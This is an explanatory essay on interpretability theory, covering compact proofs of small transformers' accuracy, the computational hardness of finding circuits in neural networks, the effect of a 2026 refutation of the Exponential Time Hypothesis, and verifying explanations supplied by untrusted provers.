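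The four-neuron network from the first section shows the effect. Suppose its task is to output 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and it is correct on seven of the eight inputs. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the network outputs 1 whenever a is positive, whatever the values of b and c. If a is zero, an unexplained b or c might be positive and make the output wrong.

| What the proof establishes from the weights | Inputs certified | Bound |
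|---|---|---|
| a is positive when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 | 110, 111 | 25% |
| Also, a and b are zero otherwise, and c is zero if x₃ is 0 | 000, 010, 100 as well | 62.5% |
| Also, c is zero if x₁ or x₂ is 1 | 011, 101 as well | 87.5% |

Causal scrubbing is much more lenient than the worst case. If b and c take their values from a random input, the first explanation scores 81% on this task instead of 25%, because b and c are usually both zero.

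### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a task they call Max-of-4. The model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, few enough to run the model on all of them and compare every proof with the true accuracy.

The model is a transformer with 8,320 weights, one layer, one attention head and no perceptron block. The attention head gives each of the four positions a score, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the information at the four positions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the sequences. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

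All 151 models work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. Full attention to a number raises that number's output score about 22 points above the average score of the other numbers.

On the sequence 12, 50, 49, 30, for example, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and 23% to 49, so the output for 50 is higher than the output for 49 by about 0.55 × 22 ≈ 12 points. On 49, 49, 50, 49, the three 49s together get 47% of the attention, and the output for 50 is only 1.5 points higher. Small effects elsewhere in the model could reverse that result.

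One such effect comes from the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the attention head. Its contributions average about 2.5 points. Position also has a small effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

### From 16.8 million sequences to 179,000 cases

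The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. It uses no explanation, takes about 2⁴⁷ operations by Gross and colleagues' count, and gives the exact average accuracy, 0.9992.

Their second proof takes about 2²⁵ operations and gives an average bound of 0.953. They call it cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here. Three insights make the proof shorter.

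The first is that the model's paths add up. The program can therefore compute five tables in advance and look up their entries instead of running the model:

- the attention score for each pair of last number and attended number (64 × 64);
- the attention score for each pair of last number and position (64 × 4);
- the effect on the outputs of attending to each number (64 × 64);
- the effect on the outputs of attending to each position (4 × 64);
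- the direct effect of the last number on the outputs (64 × 64).

Second, position hardly matters, so the program can assume the worst position for each effect on the outputs without losing much. For the attention scores, it only has to try two orders, one with the smaller numbers in the positions that attract the most attention and one with them in the positions that attract the least.

Third, the head's output is a weighted average. This lets the program skip most mixtures of numbers. Compare three sequences in which the largest number is 50 and the closest wrong answer is 49. With the approximate figures above, and leaving out the small effects, 50 wins by these margins:

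| Sequence | Margin of 50 over 49 |
|---|---|
| 49, 49, 50, 50 | 12.1 |
| 49, 48, 50, 50 | 15.8 |
| 48, 48, 50, 50 | 20.3 |

The mixed sequence lies between the two purer ones. Gross and colleagues prove that this holds whenever two different numbers are replaced by two copies of one or the other. So it is enough to check "pure" sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number.

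The proof needs the exact form of the attention shares. The simpler fact that any weighted average lies between its smallest and largest values would give a bound of 0%, because it doesn't rule out the head giving the largest number no weight, in which case the model would be wrong.

A few checks can now certify many sequences. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other three positions hold one 50 and two smaller numbers. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences, but the program checks only the 50 possible values of the third number in a pure sequence. If 48 pass, it certifies the 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences whose two smaller numbers are both among those 48. Across all combinations there are about 179,000 cases to check, and each takes only about 190 operations because the tables already contain most of the computation.

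The bound is less than five percentage points below the true accuracy. Some sequences that the model gets right fail the check because the program assumes the worst position or order rather than the actual one.

### Proofs without triples

The cubic proof still examines triples made up of the largest number, the last number and a third number. Gross and colleagues also devised 100 shorter "sub-cubic" strategies that don't go through all the triples. Of those they report in detail, the best takes about 2²¹ operations and gives an average bound of 0.702.

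Much of the saving comes from knowing that attention rises steeply with the size of a number and hardly depends on the last number. If the third number is well below the largest, it receives little attention, so its exact value barely matters. The program can therefore treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume that the head copies the worst of them. It then only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and the count of third numbers, of which there are about 6,300.

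This does not work when the next-largest number is close to the largest, so the program counts the model as wrong on those sequences. A proof that did this for every sequence with a smaller number within 4 of the largest could certify at most about 77% of sequences, even if the model were perfect.

Treating parts of the model separately also reduces the computation. Adding the direct effect of each last number to the copying effect of each largest number, for all 64 outputs, takes 64³, or about 262,000, additions. The program can instead find the worst direct effect for each output and then add that to the copying effect of each largest number, which takes about 4,100 comparisons and 4,100 additions. But the program may then combine effects that no single sequence produces.

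The "mean+diff" trick recovers part of this loss. Suppose the model's margin is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the program may look at only two of the three variables at once. In this example f does not depend on x:

| y | f | g if z = 0 | g if z = 1 | Mean of g | f + mean of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −11 | −9 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum of f + g is −1. Minimising f and g separately gives a bound of 0 − 11 = −11, because the minimum of f comes from the row where y is 1 and the minimum of g from the row where y is 0. The trick moves the mean of g into the first term. The minimum of f + mean is 0, and g never falls more than 1 below its mean, so the bound becomes 0 − 1 = −1, which equals the true minimum.

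The trick works well when g depends strongly on y and only weakly on z, and an explanation can show where this holds. In the sub-cubic proof, the trick raises the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702 without noticeably increasing the computation required.

Some strategies go further and replace a table with a simpler approximation. The main attention table has 4,096 entries, but it is almost exactly the product of one column of 64 numbers and one row of 64 numbers. The table's largest singular value, which measures the size of this product, is about 7,800, and the next largest is about 13. The program uses the product in place of the table and bounds the difference between them.

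The method of bounding the remainder matters greatly. Adding the same amount to every score in a row changes neither the attention shares nor the answer, so only differences within a row count. For a product of matrices AB, the "max row-diff" trick bounds these differences using the sizes of A's entries and the differences within B's rows, so the bound doesn't depend on how large B's entries are. If A has the row (1, −2) and B has the rows (100, 101) and (50, 50.5), no two entries in the product's row can differ by more than 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

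The next table gives average bounds for strategies with and without such tricks. All of them take 2²¹ or 2²² operations.

| Strategy | With the trick | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full tables (mean+diff) | 0.702 | 0.349 |
| Approximate attention table (max row-diff) | 0.675 | 0.284 |
| Approximate direct path (max row-diff) | 0.633 | 0.000003 |
| Both approximations (max row-diff) | 0.610 | 0.000003 |

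A bound of 0.000003 covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, fewer than the 64 in which all four numbers are equal.

The approximations in the last three rows use more understanding than the first row, but they don't shorten the proof at this size. Much of the remaining computation goes into multiplying out the table that describes copying. Gross and colleagues know that the model copies numbers, but they don't have a short description of how its matrices do this, and they could not find a way to bound that part with much less computation.

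### The cost in forward passes

Gross and colleagues had a program track the shapes of the matrices in each proof and add up the operations needed to combine them. When a proof uses a singular value decomposition, they count the operations needed to check the decomposition but not those needed to find it, which is reasonable because the prover can supply the decomposition.

The table converts these totals to forward passes using two estimates of the operations in one pass. The first divides the brute-force proof's 2⁴⁷ operations by its 2²⁴ sequences, which gives 2²³, or about 8 million. This looks far too high for such a small model. The second counts the operations directly. The model uses each of its 8,320 weights at most once per position, so four positions take about 34,000 multiplications, including those for attention. With as many additions, one pass takes roughly 2¹⁶ operations.

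| Proof | Operations reported | Forward passes at 2¹⁶ operations each | Forward passes at 2²³ operations each | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 16.8 million (one per sequence) | 16.8 million | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | About 500 | 4 | 0.953 |
| Best sub-cubic in the comparison above | 2²¹ | About 32 | 1/4 | 0.702 |

By the more cautious count, the cubic proof takes about 33,000 times less computation than brute force, while the reported totals suggest a factor of 4 million. Neither figure includes the work of finding the explanation and devising Q, which researchers did by hand.

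Sampling would give a higher lower bound on accuracy for the same amount of computation. If a model answered 500 random sequences correctly, we could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.6% of sequences. But the cubic proof leaves no chance of error from sampling. It also bounds the accuracy on each group of sequences separately, so a user can recombine these bounds for a different distribution of inputs without running the model again.

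The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the sequence. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to another 604 models, which find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. Brute force on sequences of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof gave these average bounds in under two minutes:

| Numbers in the sequence (vocabulary of 64) | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
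|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 88.4% | 56.1% |

These proofs treat the weights as real numbers and ignore the rounding that happens when the model runs. Gross and colleagues leave rounding to future work and expect existing methods to handle it.

### Does a shorter proof mean a better explanation?

To test the link between proof length and understanding, Gross and colleagues count the numbers that an explanation leaves unexplained and that a proof must therefore look up. Brute force treats the model as an arbitrary function that assigns 64 outputs to each of 2²⁴ sequences, so it leaves 2³⁰ numbers unexplained. The cubic proof leaves only the 12,800 entries of its five tables, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between about 4,000 and 8,000 numbers. Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained numbers tend to be shorter.

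Shorter proofs also tend to have worse bounds. They discard more detail, so their bounds would usually be worse even if the explanation were good. Comparing proofs of the same length is fairer. Gross and colleagues did this for proofs that replace the attention table with its leading pattern. The closer a model's table was to that pattern, the tighter its bound tended to be. In the class of proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness among the 151 models.

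This supports the idea that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds, though all the models share one architecture and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a similar result for networks that learn group operations, where a more detailed explanation tightened the bound without lengthening the proof.

A proof can also reveal something about the model. Replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row hardly changes the bound, so the direct path must depend very little on the last number. But Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

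### Why small errors ruin a proof

The attention table is the product of four matrices. Computing the product and then approximating it leaves a small error. Approximating each matrix first, and never multiplying the full matrices together, would take less computation. Each of these approximations also leaves a small error, but the proof must then allow for the worst way the errors could combine. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial.

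The worst-case error can grow much faster from layer to layer than the typical error. Suppose the error in each number in a layer is the sum of 100 errors from the layer before, each with a plus or minus sign. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel, and the sum is typically about 10 times as large as a single error. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the sum is 100 times as large. After four layers, the worst-case error is about 10,000 times the typical error.

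Running the model shows that the errors cancel, but a proof has to show why. The obvious way is to multiply out the matrices, which is the work the proof was supposed to avoid. Better methods of bounding errors help only partly. The strategies that use the least computation on attention, taking time proportional to the size of the matrices, reach an average bound of 0.316, compared with 0.675 for those that approximate the attention table as a whole.

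Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why errors cancel. If so, a better explanation of the model's main mechanism would not solve the problem, because the difficulty is in what the explanation leaves out. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

### A layer that computes an integral

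The Max-of-4 model has no perceptron block, although these blocks contain many of the weights in ordinary transformers. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a model that has one. The model adds two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Its perceptron block has 512 ReLU neurons. Earlier researchers had described the block's inputs and outputs, but had checked the description only by running all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers.

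The model represents numbers as angles. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency k, which sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as the number runs from 0 to 58. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, a neuron with angle φ contributes an amount roughly proportional to

ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ).

The neurons for one frequency have angles spread around the circle. Adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area, with φ running from −π to π, is

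(2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)).

This is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, the right answer. The full output also contains a factor that depends on a − b but is the same for every neuron of that frequency.

The explanation makes it possible to bound the error quickly. Yip and colleagues split each ReLU into a linear half, which is easy to describe exactly, and a half that contains an absolute value. For the second half, the curve never changes faster than 2 units per unit of angle, so at a distance t from a neuron's own angle, the top of its rectangle is at most 2t away from the curve. Adding up these differences takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the resulting bound holds for all values of a, b and c at once.

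Computing the bound, including the other steps, takes time proportional to the number of weights, comparable to one forward pass. Checking every pair takes 3,481 forward passes. The next table compares the bound with the true error for the model's four frequencies, both as a share of the average size of the exact area.

| Frequency | True error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
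| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

Any bound below 100% is non-vacuous in this setting, so the explanation passes, but the bounds are about 11 to 16 times the true errors. They are this loose partly because the rectangles are not centred on their neurons' angles. For frequency 12, evenly spaced and centred rectangles would give a bound of about 20%. In the trained model, an excess of rectangles in one place partly cancels a shortage next to it. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this with little computation, so the problem of compounding errors also arises within a single layer.

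The bound covers only the main calculation in the perceptron block, so it does not bound the model's accuracy. The integral also doesn't explain why the trained model performs well on pairs for which the factor that depends on a − b is close to zero, since it predicts weak outputs for them. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond to twice their main frequency, and that this second response strengthens the right answer for exactly those pairs.

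The explanation requires every neuron to use the same main frequency for its input and output, and this held in 100 of the 151 models they trained. Those 100 models gave 358 pairs of model and frequency. The true errors were below 10% in 82% of the pairs, and for that group the median error bound was about 47% of the average size of the exact area.

### Turning learned features into proofs

In both case studies, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate the writing of these proofs. A crosscoder is a separate network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that describes the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. A general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

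The recipe goes through the model layer by layer and limits how far the crosscoder's description can be from the real activations. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ.

Here Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ is the new error from predicting that layer's output from the features. Suppose each layer can triple a difference and adds a new error of 0.1. The bound is then 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three, 4.0 after four and more than 26,000 after twelve.

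Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. The simplest version of the proof describes each neuron by the one feature that contributes most to it. If two features contribute 3 and −1 to a ReLU neuron with no bias, the neuron outputs 2, but the larger feature alone would give 3, so the error is the size of the omitted contribution. If one feature always dominated, this error would be small and the proof could treat features separately. Otherwise the proof has to cover combinations of features, whose number can grow exponentially.

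In ordinary crosscoders for a small language model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% and barely reduced the accuracy of the crosscoder's description. In one middle layer, the researchers then kept only the dominant feature at each neuron. A crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63% of the performance that its full description recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

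These changes do not yet produce a useful proof of the model's performance. The bounds are non-vacuous for a single perceptron layer but vacuous for the full model. Worst-case magnification is one obstacle, and the crosscoder's poor descriptions of later layers are another. Substituting these descriptions for the real activations recovered more than 90% of the performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last. The main practical result so far is a measure of how strongly features interact, which researchers can use without completing the proof.

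### How far this is from large models

Even the cubic proof would take a lot of computation for a model with a realistic vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, and the cube of that is about 10¹⁴. The proof also relies on the model having a single attention layer and the task having an exact definition of the right answer. Gross and colleagues say that whether the approach can scale is an open question, and that the answer depends largely on whether researchers can find faithful explanations of large models.

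Progress on complete explanations has been slow even for tiny models. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters from the Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work on Max-of-4. The largest network that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but did not succeed. The Max-of-4 model is larger than any of these networks, but its explanation does not meet such a strict standard because it leaves thousands of numbers unexplained.

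Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from the goal of complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the shift to present-day needs, such as monitoring models that put less of their reasoning into words and investigating why models misbehave. Compact proofs need more than a partial explanation, because they must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation omits.

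Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. It argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If that is right, it removes one obstacle to compact proofs. But understanding each neuron is not enough for a tight bound. Yip and colleagues could write a formula for each neuron's contribution in the modular-addition model, yet their bound was still at least ten times the true error because they could not describe how the neurons' errors cancel.

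## Whether worst-case hardness applies to trained networks

The proofs that circuit questions are hard use networks nobody would train. The clique network, for example, has a small sufficient circuit only if a particular graph contains a clique. If P differs from NP, such a proof rules out a fast method that works on every network. But an engineer only needs a method that works on trained networks, and there is no obvious reason training would encode cliques in the weights. Training might even tend to produce networks whose parts are easy to separate, or networks with so many sufficient circuits that almost any search finds one.

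The satisfiability problem (SAT) suggests that trained networks could plausibly be easier to analyze than the worst case. SAT is NP-complete, yet chip designers regularly run SAT solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. The same solvers can fail on random 3-SAT formulas with fewer than a thousand variables if there are about 4.26 clauses per variable, which is roughly where random formulas stop being satisfiable. The difference depends mostly on how the clauses are connected, and real designs tend to have connections that solvers can exploit. Neural network verification is also NP-complete, yet the best tool solved 94% of the queries in the 2026 competition.

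### The reply and its weak point

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the hard questions easy, in which case general-purpose search methods might work well. But they think the evidence so far points the other way, because existing methods often disagree with one another and return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They defend worst-case analysis because it shows which questions we can answer without assuming anything about the network. This defense is reasonable while we know so little about trained weights.

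However, a method can fail on an easy problem. On the network with neurons p, q, r, u and v, greedy removal keeps all five neurons when two are enough, although trying all 32 circuits would take almost no time. Two methods can also disagree when both are right, since one network can contain several minimal circuits. When ACDC did poorly on the compiled transformers, replacing the patched values with zeros fixed it. Disagreement between heuristics is therefore weak evidence that trained networks are hard. Trained networks on which the best exact methods also fail would be stronger evidence.

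Adolfi and colleagues also write that experiments suggest worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world complexity. This is hard to accept as stated, because no actual network can be harder than the worst case for its size. The claim makes sense only if it refers to sources of difficulty that the theorems leave out, such as attention heads.

### Structure that would help

Researchers could look for several kinds of helpful structure in trained networks.

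| Structure | What it would make easier | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons that don't affect one another | Finding the smallest circuit for one input | Remove parts of two groups together and see whether the effects add up |
| Many sufficient circuits | Finding any small circuit | Test random circuits of a fixed size |
| Adding components never breaks a faithful circuit | Finding a subset-minimal circuit | Add random components to faithful circuits and count the failures |
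| Few neurons that can be either active or inactive | Verifying a claim over a region | Compute bounds on every neuron and count those still undecided |

Separate groups of neurons would help the most. Suppose 100 hidden neurons form ten groups of ten, and each group adds its own amount to a sum that must stay above zero. Testing every possible circuit would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ trials. But the analyst can test the 1,024 subsets of each group separately, in 10,240 trials, and record the most that each group can contribute with one neuron, with two, and so on. Combining these ten short lists gives the smallest sufficient circuit.

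To check whether sufficient circuits are common, an analyst could test 3,000 random circuits of the same size on one input. If all fail, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 circuits of that size are sufficient. Existing evidence from GPT-2 small is discouraging, because most random circuits were less faithful than the published ones, even when the random circuits kept 90% of the edges.

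A network's structure can make one circuit-finding problem easy while leaving another hard. All the weights in the clique network are positive, so a faithful circuit stays faithful when neurons are added. One greedy pass therefore finds a subset-minimal circuit, but finding the smallest faithful circuit is still NP-hard.

The number of undecided neurons limits the work of verification. If 20 neurons out of 10,000 can be either active or inactive in a region, there are at most about a million cases, and each is a linear problem. Interval bounds give a quick first count of these neurons. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 5% of the queries about one such set of image classifiers.

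An analyst can also measure difficulty without guessing its cause, by giving a local circuit search to a SAT solver and comparing how the solving time grows with size for trained networks, the same networks with their weights shuffled, and clique networks. Slow growth for only the trained networks would be good evidence for the objection. Where exact search takes too long, the analyst can compare the size of a heuristic's circuit with a proven lower bound. For Hadad and colleagues' digit classifier, such bounds did not rule out that some greedy circuits were already as small as possible, which slightly favours the objection, but only for a tiny network.

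Cryptographic work on hiding behaviour in neural networks shows that somebody could build hard cases on purpose, even if training never produced them by accident.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a more precise claim about the worst case than P ≠ NP. It stated that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes

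(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps for a formula with n variables and m clauses. It also counts the satisfying assignments. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis independently. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both companies checked their results in Lean, although Szeider notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

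The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than a fixed fraction of n. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms natural, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million variables and still 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of the algorithm with a small example. Take the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)", which has five satisfying assignments. A formula is easy to count if it splits into parts with no variables in common, because one can count each part and multiply. This one doesn't split, because both clauses use x₂. So the algorithm replaces x₂ in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number it can vary:

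- At T = 0 the formula is the original one.
- At T = 1 the second clause becomes "x₃ or x₃". The formula now splits, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3.
- In between, the total is a polynomial in T, here 5 − 2T. Its value at T = 1 is 3 and its slope is −2, so its value at T = 0 must be 5.

For a large formula, the polynomial has a much higher degree, and the algorithm needs more values of T and higher derivatives. The derivatives take a lot of computation because the formula splits only at the chosen values of T, not right beside them. OpenAI gets its best bound from a different method, which combines tables of numbers along a network.

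### Why no check becomes faster

Several researchers have calculated how large a formula must be before the new algorithms help. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones and improves it. The figures in the table measure different things, but all are far too large to reach in practice, since the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

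| Algorithm | Size below which there is no gain | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text: still an exhaustive search | 2^(10¹⁰) variables | Szeider |
| OpenAI, best bound: still an exhaustive search | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses | Szeider |
| OpenAI, best bound: proved running time still above 2ⁿ, for a bounded number of clauses per variable | More than 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses | Dias and Lima |
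| Anthropic, counting solutions with one clause per variable | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses | Majdoddin |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | 2⁴²⁰ clauses | Majdoddin |
| The improved version, for any 3-SAT formula | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables | Majdoddin |

Majdoddin also estimates that no algorithm that uses the same kind of grid as Anthropic's can gain anything for general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A practical version would therefore need a new idea as well as better constants.

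Others have simplified the proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter arguments within days, aiming for simplicity rather than the best running time. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

The result also doesn't extend to all of NP. Lance Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that it gives nothing new for subset sum, the problem behind some of the hardness results for perceptrons, because translating that problem into 3-SAT takes too many variables. Even a modest increase in the number of variables can cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points to graph problems whose natural translation takes about n log n variables for n vertices, which is too many.

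Circuit searches seem to have the same problem. A network with 1,000 neurons has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits. A straightforward formula for the search has to describe every neuron's sum, so its number of variables grows with the number of connections. If the network has 250,000 connections, the formula would have at least 250,000 variables. Even an algorithm that needed only 2^(n/100) steps for n variables would take at least 2²⁵⁰⁰ steps, far more than trying every circuit.

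### Which theorems lose support

Proofs of NP-, coNP- and Σ₂ᵖ-hardness do not depend on the hypothesis, and the new algorithms are far from running in polynomial time, so the circuit results in the main table still hold.

W[1]-hardness relies on the assumption that FPT differs from W[1]. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*, Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum describe ETH as some evidence for this assumption, because ETH implies it. The assumption is not known to imply ETH, so refuting ETH would remove a reason to believe the assumption without showing that it is false.

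*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes a closer connection. One version of ETH is equivalent to the statement that FPT differs from M[1], a class contained in W[1]. The new algorithms refute that version too, so every problem in M[1] is fixed-parameter tractable. This is a weak reason to be less confident that FPT differs from W[1], because the algorithms do not carry over to CLIQUE, the standard W[1]-complete problem.

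For example, the search for a clique of ten vertices among 1,000 can be written as a formula with only 100 variables, using 10 bits for each vertex in the clique. The formula also needs clauses to rule out every pair of vertices without an edge, in every pair of positions. If half the possible edges are missing, that takes about 22 million clauses, each with 20 variables or negated variables. Splitting each clause into clauses of three adds 17 new variables, or nearly 400 million in total.

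The lower bounds on running time that assumed ETH, including those for network verification, do lose their basis. They excluded some faster algorithms that W[1]-hardness allows. Looking for a clique of 16 vertices in a graph with 1,000 by checking every set of 16 means checking about 4 × 10³⁴ sets. For a fixed k, the number of sets of k vertices among n grows as nᵏ. An algorithm whose exponent was √k instead of k would need only about 1,000⁴ = 10¹² steps to look for the same clique. ETH ruled out such an algorithm, but W[1]-hardness doesn't, because the exponent still grows with k. As Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false, and nobody has derived a faster algorithm of this kind from the refutation.

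Some of these bounds may be recoverable in a weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this claim because their exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99, or n raised to any other fixed power below 1. Brunner and colleagues also show that the bound carries over to another problem if a reduction turns a formula with s variables and clauses into an instance of that problem whose size is proportional to s.

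Their rule applies directly to verification. The corrected reduction from 3-SAT uses one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable, so a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives about 600 ReLUs. Therefore, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can verify every network with N ReLUs in 2^(N^0.99) steps, though for an engineer this bound is hardly different from the old one.

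Lower bounds that depend on the number of inputs need another assumption. Molter discusses Szeider's hypothesis about finding cliques in a grid of k × k vertices. The hypothesis implies the old bound for CLIQUE and also that FPT differs from W[1]. Bounds for networks that follow from the CLIQUE bound would hold again under this hypothesis.

### How to read a hardness result

Four checks are usually enough to decide whether a hardness theorem matters for a given task.

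1. Identify the exact query. Finding the smallest circuit that matches on one input is NP-hard, but finding a circuit with one known breaking point is quick. If the easier answer would do, the theorem is no obstacle.
2. See which quantities the theorem allows to grow. Finding a small circuit stays hard in networks with four layers, so making a network shallower does not help in general. Testing robustness is manageable when the suspect region is small.
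3. Find the assumption. P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1] are still standing. If a paper from before October 2026 gives a specific running time as a lower bound, it may depend on ETH, and one should look for a version under a different hypothesis.
4. Look at the networks in the proof. If they are perceptrons wired to represent a graph or a formula, the theorem rules out a guarantee for all perceptrons. To predict how a search will do on a trained model, it is better to run it on smaller models of the same kind and see how the time grows. If the model comes from someone who might want the check to fail, those runs are a poor guide, and the worst case is the one to plan for.

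## When a cheap checker is possible in principle

Someone who receives an explanation from an untrusted prover only has to check it, not repeat the search that found it. How much work the check takes depends on the claim. Some claims can be confirmed with one forward pass. Others probably lack a short written proof for some networks, but even then a checker can sometimes get a reliable answer by questioning the prover.

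### Claims with short certificates

Every true claim in NP has a short certificate. For the claim that some input makes the circuit disagree with the network, the certificate is that input. Finding it may take a very long search, but only the prover has to do it.

Deciding whether they agree on every input is coNP-complete. If every true claim of agreement had a polynomial-size certificate that could be checked in polynomial time, then so would every "yes" answer to a problem in coNP, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt this, though nobody has disproved it. NP ≠ coNP is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because NP might equal coNP even if P and NP differ.

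Long certificates also occur in practice. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) notes that proofs for complex SAT problems can take up petabytes.

Claims about the smallest circuit combine both kinds of evidence. In the four-neuron network, no circuit with fewer than two hidden neurons matches the full network on every input, and two inputs are enough to show this. Input 001 rules out the empty circuit, {a}, and {b}, and input 110 rules out {c}. In a large network, a short list of inputs might also rule out every smaller circuit, but checking that it does can be coNP-complete.

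### Why particular networks can still have short proofs

The barrier concerns how certificate length grows across all networks. It doesn't determine how long the proof must be for any one network, and some very large claims have very short proofs.

Take a network with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀ − 99)

The network outputs 1 if a + b is positive. The circuit {a} matches it on all 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs because a is positive whenever b is. A checker needs only two inequalities to confirm this. If b is positive, the xᵢ add up to more than 99. The last 98 of them add up to at most 98, so x₁ + x₂ is more than 1 and a is positive too.

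A cautious organisation can choose to accept only explanations that come with a proof it can feasibly check. It will reject some true claims, but it won't accept a false one. This gives the prover a reason to choose networks and circuits that are easy to prove things about.

### What questions can add

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a written certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader can check but can't question. An interactive proof lets the checker ask questions that the prover can't predict.

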